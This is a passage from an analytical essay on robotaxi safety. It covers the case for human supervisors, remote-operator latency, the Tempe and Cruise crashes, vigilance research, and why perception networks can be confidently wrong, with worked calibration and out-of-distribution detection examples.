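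The case is evidence that a known problem can remain unsolved. Waymo had many sightings, a diagnosis, a targeted fix and a school district willing to help, but its cars still passed stopped buses. In Li and colleagues' terms, the later incidents that the fix did not cover were new failures, though an observer would have called them the same one. Good–Turing estimates that treat "school bus" as a single type would not count them as new.

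The bus case is weaker evidence about data and model size. The recall remedy changed the software's priorities rather than training a network on more examples of buses, and NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents. Koopman suspects end-to-end learning but says nobody has shown it to be the cause. Waymo's own account of the first fault, in which one feature yields to buses and another avoids blocking them, doesn't particularly suggest it. One persistent behaviour at one company also cannot show how well retraining works on average, because successful fixes are rarely reported.

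The August release may matter more for the experience view than the failed fix. By Waymo's account, the cars already had the feature for priority vehicles without this problem, and an update to the prediction method introduced the problem. The table above was calculated as if fixes introduced no new surprises. Suppose instead that each release removes 30 per cent of the remaining surprises but adds 0.03 new ones per million miles. The rate then levels off at 0.03/0.30 = 0.1 per million miles, or one surprise per ten million miles. To get below that level, the developer has to catch new faults before release.

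Somebody also has to notice the faults that get through. Koopman points out that the Austin reports exist mainly because the district's buses carry cameras that record passing cars, while the Atlanta reports depended on people who happened to be watching.

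## The supervision view: a person should watch the car at all times

On the supervision view, a company should pay someone to watch each car while it drives, with the power to stop it, rather than rely on bystanders to notice the car's mistakes. This is the only human safeguard that can work when the car does not detect a problem.

In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman makes a supervisor responsible for "intervening when needed, even if the vehicle does not ask for help". The supervisor may sit in the car, ride in a chase car or watch through a data link. They may have a steering wheel and pedals or only an emergency stop button.

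A supervisor reduces the part of the risk that better remote assistance cannot reach. In the formula for residual risk, the car mishandles λ(1 − d) situations per million miles without flagging them. If a supervisor catches a share s of these in time,

residual rate = λ(1 − d)(1 − s) + λd(1 − r).

With the starting figures (λ = 10, d = 0.90, r = 0.95), a supervisor who catches 80 per cent of the unflagged situations cuts the residual from 1.45 to 0.65 per million miles. This estimate ignores any crashes the supervisor causes by stepping in wrongly.

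There is good reason to hope that s is high. A gap in the training data, such as a lack of pedestrians in yellow raincoats, can mislead both the driving software and a monitor trained on the same recordings, but a human supervisor would still recognize the pedestrian. People fail for other reasons, such as boredom, so their failures should coincide with the car's less often than the monitor's would.

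### Who still watches

Developers normally test new software with a safety driver behind the wheel. When Tesla launched its public robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, a safety monitor sat in the passenger seat, as The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* describes.

In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides without a monitor in the car. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) reported that safety monitors were following in chase cars, although BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* cautions that nobody had officially confirmed what the second car was doing. According to the news site Electrek, Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company was starting with a few unmonitored cars and keeping monitors in the rest of the fleet.

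*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that by August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision. On 3 September Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed a million "unsupervised" miles, up from 380,000 in late July. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) explains that "unsupervised" means without a monitor inside the vehicle. At the human benchmark rates in Waymo's comparison, a million miles would produce about four injury crashes and 0.2 crashes with a serious injury, so Tesla's total is far too small to show whether removing the monitors has made severe crashes more likely.

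Tesla's remote staff do not seem to have taken over the monitors' job. Miller writes that they monitor the Austin fleet, but Tesla told Markey in a letter that they watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when software assigns it to them. They can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, so they could not take over a car that was about to hit someone at 40 mph.

A person in the driver's seat does not always count as a supervisor. A few weeks after Aurora launched its driverless trucks in May 2025, it moved an observer from the back seat to the driver's seat because PACCAR, its manufacturing partner, had asked for someone in that seat. Aurora insisted that the observer would not operate the truck.

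Baidu launched its robotaxis in China with remote operators who could take control, and Miller reports that Baidu and WeRide, another Chinese company, use remote staff who can drive the cars. This doesn't mean that anyone watches each car all the time. A comment under Koopman's article on remote drivers repeats hearsay from a webinar attendee that Chinese companies now have more than ten cars per remote supervisor.

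Pony.ai's ratio of 20 cars per remote operator is better documented, but it probably does not describe supervision. Tiancheng Lou, chief technology officer of the company, which then had more than 1,700 robotaxis, said on its *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that remote assistants give only high-level guidance and "do not control the car". He said this prevents an assistant's wrong input or a network delay from causing an accident. Waymo's ratio of about one agent to 43 cars does not describe supervision either.

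Watching every car at all times would take many more people. If Waymo's cars average 15 mph, four million miles a week means that about 1,600 of them are on the road at a typical moment. Watching them one to one would require 1,600 people on duty instead of 70, and more at busy times. With ten cars per supervisor, the number falls to 160, which a company might well be able to afford, but each car would get only a tenth of a supervisor's attention.

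### How far a car travels before a person can act

A car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres a second. The table shows how far it travels during the one-way network delays that companies reported to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, and during two of Koopman's estimates of how long a person needs to take over.

| Source of delay | Time | Distance at 40 mph | Distance at 10 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
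| May Mobility, average | 100–140 ms | 1.8–2.5 m | about 0.5 m |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | 2.7 m | 0.7 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3.6 m | 0.9 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | 4.5 m | 1.1 m |
| Motional, car to centre | 300 ms | 5.4 m | 1.3 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 6.0 m | 1.5 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 8.9 m | 2.2 m |
| Person ready to take over, nothing unusual happening | 10 s | about 180 m | 45 m |
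| Person joining in the middle of an emergency | 45 s | about 800 m | 200 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave Markey's office no latency figures. Tesla's omission matters more, because its remote staff can drive the cars.

The network delay affects a remote supervisor twice, when the video travels to the centre and when the command travels back. Suppose a person takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A supervisor in the car can stop it from 40 mph in about 50 metres. A remote supervisor with a delay of 250 milliseconds each way starts braking half a second later, and the car is still doing about 25 mph at the 50-metre mark. With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, it is doing about 19 mph. (The speed at that point is √(2avt), where a is the braking rate, v the original speed and t the extra delay.) Waymo's delay figures come from a system built for advice,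 in which such delays matter far less.

Steering over a delayed link is harder still. Markey's office cites *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving? Sure, but Latency Matters* (Neumeier et al., 2019) for the claim that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The study supports a slightly weaker claim, that the 28 people it tested in a driving simulator already drove worse at about 300 milliseconds. Markey's office adds that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

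Even half a second is short compared with the time needed to understand a scene. *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) tested 34 people with animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. They placed the cars better as the clips grew longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgements of speed were still improving at 20. These were ordinary traffic scenes on a good screen, so Koopman's 45 seconds for an emergency seen over a video link is plausible, though still an estimate.

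This delay is the strongest practical argument for supervision. Someone who has been watching the road for the past minute already understands most of what is happening on it. A remote supervisor who is paying attention might need two seconds in all, whereas an assistant who has just opened the video might need twenty or more.

### A child between parked cars

Some hazards develop too fast for even an attentive remote supervisor to react. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She then moved forward and quickly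 crossed the road between her vehicle and a large SUV in front of it.

The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries. A remote agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The NTSB mentions no contact with an agent before the collision and does not say whether the car had requested help.

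The car braked, so it had detected the girl, and in that sense this was not an unrecognised case. The NTSB does not give the time between her appearance and the impact. But at a running speed of 3 metres per second, she would have crossed the three or four metres from the queue to the far side of the Waymo in little more than a second. With 1.5 seconds to react and the delay Waymo reports for its US centres, a remote supervisor's command would have taken effect after 1.8 seconds, by which time the car would have covered nearly 14 metres.

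A supervisor could have helped only by acting earlier. Parents were dropping off children beside a line of stationary cars, and a cautious person might have slowed the Waymo to 10 mph before anyone stepped out. The car was driving within the limit, which had risen from 15 mph to 25 mph about 40 feet before the crash site. A supervisor who stepped in at every such place would hold up a lot of traffic, but might occasionally prevent an injury that neither the car's brakes nor a remote assistant could.

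### The Tempe crash

Anyone arguing for or against human supervision has to address the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

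The car was travelling at about 44 mph and was some 110 metres from Herzberg when its sensors detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched its classification of her several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The system detected her but misinterpreted the data, so this is a clear example of a case that went unrecognised until the last moments.

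With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to step in. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked away from the road for about a third of the trip, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

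So the Tempe crash supports supervision and also shows how it fails. The car did not recognise the danger, but the person at the controls could have, with more than five seconds to spare. Even a remote supervisor on a slow connection could have stopped the car. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to lose concentration while supervising a system that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Its managers could review video of the drivers but rarely did. Koopman argues that it is unjust to scapegoat an operator for an inherently unsafe system design. Tempe is an obvious case to judge by that standard, because the driver chose to watch her phone while operating a system that Uber had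 built to depend on her never doing so.

### Why attention fades

Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when Britain's air force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report the rare times it jumped twice as far. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

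Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) found much the same with cars in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*. Their participants watched for hazards the automation might miss while a simulated car drove itself for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, which suggests the decline was not just laziness.

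Watching several vehicles does not necessarily keep people more alert. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings and colleagues had people supervise simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted almost half the time. Four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time, and one of them did well by checking the vehicles at regular intervals. Checking at intervals may work when a vehicle can wait a few minutes for a decision, but not when a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

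A robotaxi supervisor would have even less to do. Under the formula's starting figures, the car mishandles one situation per million miles without flagging it. A supervisor who watches one car for 2,000 hours a year at an average of 15 mph sees 30,000 miles of driving, and would meet one such situation in about 33 years. They would probably step in more often for minor errors, which might help them stay alert. But as the car improves, its mistakes become rarer, so the supervisor gets less practice and has less reason to expect one. The share s that the supervisor catches may therefore fall as λ does, so a detection rate measured on an early test car may not hold for a mature one.

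### Slower cars, alerts and fewer cars per person

Supporters of supervision can reply that a company can design the job around these limits. Low speed helps most. At 10 mph, a remote supervisor who reacts in 1.5 seconds over a link with half a second of total delay can stop the car in about 10 metres, compared with nearly 60 at 40 mph. Koopman thinks remote driving might work in small, carefully chosen areas with very reliable dedicated connections, though he adds that most of the world does not fit that description.

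Tesla's crash reports show that low speed limits the damage from a remote operator's mistakes but does not prevent them. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three collisions with a remote operator in control. In July 2025 an operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In both cases the safety monitor in the car had asked for help. In May 2026 an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, causing only minor damage.

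Every remote intervention in these reports ended in a collision, as Electrek remarks, because crash reports leave out the interventions that went well. Tesla does not disclose how many of those there were. By November, the anonymous blogger Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted five interventions by teleoperators in the latest crash reports, also without a total for comparison. In the three collisions that Electrek describes, the operators were recovering stuck cars, so the reports are little evidence of how well a supervisor who had been watching all along would do.

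Alerts could direct a supervisor's attention to the car that needs it, when it needs it. A monitor that raises too many false alarms for a remote assistance centre might still be useful here, because a supervisor who is already watching can check an alert with a glance. But supervisors may come to rely on the alerts and stop looking at cars that have not raised one. They would then depend on alerts as remote assistants do, and nobody would notice a hazard that the monitor missed.

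Working conditions matter too. May Mobility, an American company that runs driverless shuttles, gives its remote assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Interiano writes that Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Tesla uses software to detect inattention among its remote staff. All three companies designed these practices for people who answer requests, and a supervisor who has to watch continuously would probably need shorter stretches of work. Employers could borrow a method from airport security, where the scanning software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag. Inserting staged hazards into the video would keep supervisors in practice and let employers measure how many they catch.

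A supervisor who divides their attention equally among ten cars has only a one in ten chance of looking at the right one when a hazard appears. Two cars may also need help at once. If each car needs a minute of attention per hour, there is about a 14 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine will need help during any one intervention. Assigning each supervisor a single car avoids both problems, but it makes the job as monotonous and expensive as it can be.

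Supervision therefore suits a car that still makes frequent mistakes better than one that almost never does. It makes sense during testing and when a service enters a new city, but it becomes less reliable just when a company most wants to stop paying for it. Until then, it can provide a record that the other approaches lack, of the times when the car failed to ask for help and a supervisor stepped in to prevent a crash.

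How long a company should keep its supervisors depends on whether a car can tell when it needs help. If a network can be confidently wrong in ways that no score or second network reveals, automated monitors will miss some errors that only better driving or a watching person can address. Developers and their critics also interpret the same incidents differently, and judging between them requires knowing whether the car detected any uncertainty before things went wrong and whether it asked for help. The problem underlying both disagreements is how to count the times a car needs help but doesn't ask for it once nobody is watching.

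## Why a driving model can be confident and wrong

If a car asks for help when its confidence falls below a threshold, the way its software calculates confidence determines when it asks. Most perception networks derive both their answer and their confidence from the same scores, so a network can assign as much confidence to a wrong answer about something unfamiliar as it would to a right answer about something familiar.

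### From scores to percentages

Suppose a network sorts objects into road signs, pedestrians and vehicles. For each image it calculates three scores, z₁, z₂ and z₃, which can be any numbers. A formula called the softmax then turns each score into a probability:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃))

A person in a yellow raincoat steps in front of the camera. The training data contained plenty of yellow signs but no yellow raincoats, and the network produces these (invented) scores:

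| Class | Score z | e^z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road sign | 6 | 403.4 | 98.0% |
| Pedestrian | 2 | 7.4 | 1.8% |
| Vehicle | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2% |

A driving network can assign 98 per cent confidence to classifying a person as a road sign without malfunctioning. The softmax function converts the network's raw scores into probabilities, and it turns a four-point lead for "road sign" over "person" into about 98 per cent, whatever caused the lead.

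The softmax always divides 100 per cent of the probability among the three classes, even when the object, such as a deer, belongs to none of them. A developer can add a fourth class for everything else, but then has to supply examples of it, and those examples won't include objects that nobody thought of.

The formula also ignores how high the scores are overall. Scores of −4, −8 and −10 give the same 98 per cent as 6, 2 and 0, because the gaps are the same. Yet low scores for every class might mean that the image resembles none of them. Some detectors therefore use the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, known as the energy score, which is about −4 for the lower set of scores and 6 for the higher set. This helps only when unfamiliar objects get low scores.

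### Confidence far from the training data

One might expect a network to become less confident as its inputs become stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network eventually does the opposite. Its building block, the ReLU, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score changes in a straight line as the input changes. The proof then runs as follows:

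1. Take almost any input and multiply all its values by a factor α that keeps growing. The input moves outwards along a straight line.
2. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, each score rises or falls at a constant rate. One class has the highest rate, so its lead over the others grows without limit.
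4. The softmax turns an ever larger lead into a probability that approaches 100 per cent.

In the raincoat example, doubling the scores to 12, 4 and 0 would raise the confidence from 98 to 99.97 per cent. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical rates within a region, and Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that normal training would break this condition. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax, only postpones the effect.

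The theorem doesn't directly apply to cameras, because pixel values have a maximum and an image can't be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on networks trained on four standard image collections. They multiplied images of random noise until each network was 99.9 per cent confident, then cut the values back to the permitted range. The normally trained networks were still more than 95 per cent confident on at least 98.7 per cent of the resulting images, which were valid but meaningless.

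Real photographs gave less extreme results. A network trained on small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles averaged 95 per cent confidence on new pictures of the same kinds and 80 per cent on photographs of house numbers. Despite this drop, a confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the familiar pictures also accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers.

Training can reduce this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues used noise for half of the training images and trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes, both for each noise image and for the most misleading similar image they could find. The same threshold test then accepted only 12 per cent of the house numbers. But when the unfamiliar pictures showed other everyday objects in much the same style as the training pictures, the share accepted fell only from 72 to 71 per cent. The training had mainly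 lowered the network's confidence on images that look very different from its training data, but the most dangerous surprises for a car may look almost ordinary.

These were small networks by today's standards. The proof also doesn't cover transformers, which many newer driving models use, because their attention layers don't produce straight-line scores. An older type of classifier doesn't behave this way either. It scores an input by its distance from the training examples, and gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from all of them.

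### Noise and lack of knowledge

A driving model can give a probability of 50 per cent for two different reasons. The first is that the outcome is unpredictable. If half of all cyclists at a junction turn left, half go straight on and none signals, even a perfect model should give each path 50 per cent. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard term *aleatoric* for uncertainty inherent in the situation. The second is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data.

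An ensemble of networks can separate the two to some extent. If p is the probability that one network gives to a left turn, and p̄ is the average over all the networks, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The left side is the total uncertainty, the first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the variance is the epistemic part. If four networks all predict 50 per cent, the total of 0.25 is entirely aleatoric. If two predict 95 per cent and two predict 5 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but 0.20 of the 0.25 is epistemic because the networks disagree.

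A remote assistant can help with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. For example, a person can recognise a raincoat unlike any in the model's training data. But the assistant can't know which way a cyclist will turn, so the car should leave room for both paths and needn't ask. Ideally, then, epistemic uncertainty would trigger the request for help.

But if all four networks have the same gap in their training data and each gives the person in the raincoat a 2 per cent chance of being a pedestrian, the variance between their predictions is zero and the ensemble does not detect the gap.

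Rueß and Burton add "ontological" uncertainty, which arises when the world contains conditions the designers did not consider. A deer creates this uncertainty for the three-class network because every copy has the same three classes, none of which fits a deer.

### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar data

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the objects it labels with 90 per cent confidence, it should label 90 per cent correctly. To calculate the usual measure, expected calibration error, researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model labels 600 objects with 95 per cent confidence and gets 93 per cent right, and labels another 400 with 70 per cent confidence and gets 60 per cent right. Its expected calibration error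 is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 percentage points.

A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If 2 per cent of objects are pedestrians, a model that gives every object a 2 per cent chance of being a pedestrian is perfectly calibrated but can't tell pedestrians from other objects.

A driving model's confidence can match its accuracy on the training data but not in a place with a different mix of objects. Suppose that 998 of every 1,000 yellow objects in the training data are signs and two are people, and that the model cannot tell them apart. It labels each one a sign with 99.8 per cent confidence, which matches how often it is right. On a wet morning outside a school, 300 of the next 1,000 yellow objects are children in raincoats. The model still labels each one a sign with 99.8 per cent confidence, because that figure came from the mix in the training data, but it is now right only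 70 per cent of the time.

Ovadia and colleagues measured this effect on two collections of photographs. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each, and compared methods of estimating confidence. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points for three of these methods. A quarter of the distorted sets had an error at or above the upper-quartile figure.

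| Distorted photographs | Ordinary network | After temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes), median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |

Developers choose the constant for temperature scaling on familiar data. The method works well on that data, but its advantage shrinks as distortion grows. In a test on advertising data, it gave worse probabilities under changed conditions than no correction. Ensembles did best overall, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Every method still got worse as the data moved further from the training set. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under moderate or severe distortion.

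Inputs from new classes were even harder. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them with sequences from 60 other classes mixed in. Even the best method was right on fewer than 65 per cent of the predictions it made with at least 90 per cent confidence.

Cars need calibration at very high confidence levels, where it is hardest to check. Under Chow's rule, a car might need 99.9 per cent confidence before it acts. The best median in the table is an average calibration error of three percentage points, which is 30 times the 0.1 per cent risk that threshold is meant to allow.

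### What a detector of unfamiliar inputs can learn

Instead of relying on the confidence score, a developer might train a separate detector to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The detector would have to learn only from familiar examples, because unfamiliar ones are by definition missing from the training data. Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when this is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022).

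Let S be a sample of n familiar examples and A(S) the detector that a learning algorithm A produces from it. In use, the detector meets a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in unknown proportions. Let R be its average error on that mixture and R* the lowest error that any detector of the same type could achieve. The task counts as learnable if some algorithm guarantees

E[R(A(S)) − R*] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

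E is the average over possible samples. The same ε(n) must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs the developer wants to cover, so the answer depends on how wide that range is.

If the range includes every possible combination, no algorithm succeeds, because the same input can come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar source. The best way to treat such an input depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which can't be learned from the training data.

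Fang and colleagues proved that even without overlap, learning fails if the detector has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar, and belongs to a type that could flag any given input as unfamiliar. Ordinary neural networks generally meet the first condition.

Koopman's example of a damp road gives a rough idea of why a driving model can be confident and wrong. Suppose a training set contains dry roads and wet roads. Damp roads could be a part of ordinary driving that the sample happened to miss, or they could be a new danger. The training data are the same in either case, so the algorithm produces the same detector, which must be wrong about damp roads in one of the two cases.

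*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang et al., 2024) reports similar limits for detectors that only have to rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the failure either.

When familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, a fully connected network can learn to detect unfamiliar ones if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition, but the number of possible one-megapixel colour images has over seven million digits. The theorem also requires a sufficiently large network and gives no practical estimate of how much training data is needed.

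Fang and colleagues show that a suitable type of model can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs when a minimum distance separates them from familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) identify more cases where detection is learnable in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish between learning where the amount of data needed can be stated in advance and learning that eventually succeeds but without a limit on the data that can be stated in advance.

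| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Learnable eventually? | Learnable from an amount of data known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and either kind has a smoothly varying density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
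| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No | No |
| As above, and familiar inputs also have a continuous distribution | Yes | No |

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on standard tests because the test data happen to have such favourable properties. Hein and colleagues' experiment with house numbers and everyday objects fits this explanation, since the network learned to assign lower confidence to the kind of image that looked very different.

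These theorems show that no detector can be guaranteed to work for every kind of surprise. They do not rule out detectors for particular kinds, and Fang and colleagues recommend designing different detectors for different situations. The theorems also concern whether an input is unfamiliar, which is only loosely related to whether the model gets it wrong.

### Familiar objects in a new combination

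Koopman's stop sign is hard for all of these methods because the car should stop and then continue if the pole is fixed in the ground, but remain stopped if a road worker is holding it. The person, the pole and the sign are all familiar, and a network may identify each of them correctly with justified confidence.

The difference lies in how they relate to one another. Koopman lists clues that a driver might use, such as whether the person is wearing high-visibility clothing and whether the pole touches the road surface, but none is reliable by itself. The roadworks may be out of sight round a corner, and a detailed map of permanent signs may be wrong or missing.

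Small changes matter near schools too. A crossing guard's stop paddle means "stay stopped" when the guard holds it out, but not when it hangs at their side. The stop sign on a school bus applies only when its arm is extended. Koopman also asks how a car would respond to a student wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it, and whether its sign detection would overrule its pedestrian detection.

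A detector cannot simply flag every new combination, because a car will meet new ones on almost every trip and nearly all of them are harmless. Just 1,000 familiar elements can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, even before considering where each element is or what it is doing. The detector would have to flag only the few combinations that change what the car should do, and identifying those takes much of the understanding the car lacks.

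If a parked van hides the foot of a sign's pole, the camera image could show either a fixed sign or one that can turn, and no detector can tell which from that image alone. The car could get more information by moving slightly or by waiting to see whether the sign turns, but it has a reason to do so only if its training included both kinds of sign. A network trained only on fixed signs will treat the image as an ordinary junction.

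### Right about the scene, wrong about the next move

A car can also perceive everything correctly and still make a mistake. The Cruise car that stopped in the middle of a junction had detected the oncoming car but mispredicted its path. Waymo's cars perceived the stopped school buses, but their software made them move off to avoid blocking the buses.

High confidence in perception does not prevent errors in prediction. One network may correctly detect a child standing at the kerb with 99.9 per cent confidence. A second network then forecasts a 1 per cent chance that the child will step out, based on thousands of recordings of children who stayed put. If a ball has just rolled into the road, the true chance might be 30 per cent. Checking the perception confidence against a threshold would not reveal this error in the forecast.

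Rueß and Burton propose that a car's model of its surroundings should give a confidence level for the position and movement of every relevant object. It might also give one for whether it has identified the objects correctly and contains no "ghosts" (objects that are not there). A planner could then brake earlier for a cyclist whose movement is uncertain. But these figures describe the scene and don't give the chance that the planned manoeuvre is right.

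Planning software written as rules may have no confidence level. If its designers decided that a car should clear the way for a bus and overlooked school buses, the software follows the rule as written. Rueß and Burton call the difference between what designers intend and what they specify a semantic gap. A car that correctly follows a faulty specification has no internal signal that anything is wrong.

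### End-to-end and vision-language models

An end-to-end model has no separate planner and may produce only a path or a steering command, so there may be no label such as "road sign, 98 per cent" to inspect. Developers can have the model produce several possible paths with a probability for each. Those probabilities also come from training and need the same calibration checks under changed conditions.

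Engineers will also struggle to find a confidently wrong behaviour by inspecting the model. Salay and Czarnecki scored the software-checking methods in ISO 26262, the main standard on malfunctions in vehicle electronics, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. By that measure, about half of the verification and testing methods remain usable when a component has no written specification, and only about a quarter of the verification methods remain usable when people can't interpret the component. Most end-to-end networks have both problems.

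There is little direct evidence on the newest models. Koopman wrote in 2026 that machine learning is inherently prone to over-confidence on edge cases and that the problem is far from solved, but he gave no measurements from a current driving system.

The monitor that Advani and colleagues built for the path-planning network VAD is more encouraging, since its success suggests that VAD's outputs contain signs of its errors. But the monitor is a second model that had to learn from examples of failure before it could use those signs, which is different from VAD having a confidence score that tracks its own mistakes.

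A vision-language model asked how sure it is that a lane is open might answer "95 per cent". It generates that figure like any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece, so the figure need not match how often the model is right. To check whether it does, a developer has to compare many such answers with what was actually on the road, including in conditions that the training data did not cover. The robotaxi companies do not publish these comparisons, so outsiders cannot tell how well the confidence of the cars now in service matches their accuracy.

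## Incidents in which the car did not recognise the danger

The public record of incidents also seldom shows whether the car detected any uncertainty. The most detailed accounts are often the recall reports that companies file with NHTSA, which describe what the software did wrong, which events revealed the fault and how the company plans to correct it. They often omit whether the car contacted the company's remote staff for help.

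### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to Koopman and Widen, the robotaxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then lost track of her and began to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her along, and stopped again with her pinned almost entirely under its rear.

The car had braked for the woman, so its model of the street must at first have contained something where she was, but she dropped out of the model after the impact. Cruise recalled the software the following month and attributed the pull-over to a further error, in which the system had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Getting out of traffic is a reasonable way to reach a minimal risk condition when another car has clipped a robotaxi's side, but a robotaxi with a person underneath it has to stay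 where it is.

By Cummings's account, this car alerted its remote staff but began to pull over without waiting for a reply. It moved about 20 feet and reached about 7 miles per hour, which would take roughly four seconds at steady acceleration from a standstill. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant needs tens of seconds to understand a complex scene, so one who opened the video only after the alert could not have prevented the dragging. Assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a link delay of 0.3 seconds, a supervisor who was already watching could have stopped the car after about five feet, provided that a camera showed where the woman was.

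The remote staff could not help mainly because Cruise had designed the car to act before they answered. The car was stationary and had registered a collision, so waiting for an answer would have done little more than block a lane. Koopman and Widen call it "highly problematic" to move a vehicle before establishing the location of the pedestrian it has just hit. A rule that the car stays put after any collision until a person has looked through its cameras does not depend on the software still tracking the victim, nor does it require a faster assistant or a constant supervisor.

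According to Koopman and Widen, Cruise tried to portray the crash as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. The way the woman came to be in front of the robotaxi was unusual, but it is much easier to foresee that a person may be lying under a car that has just hit them. The second part of the crash was avoidable and happened because the robotaxi did not account for this possibility.

### Two collisions with one pickup truck

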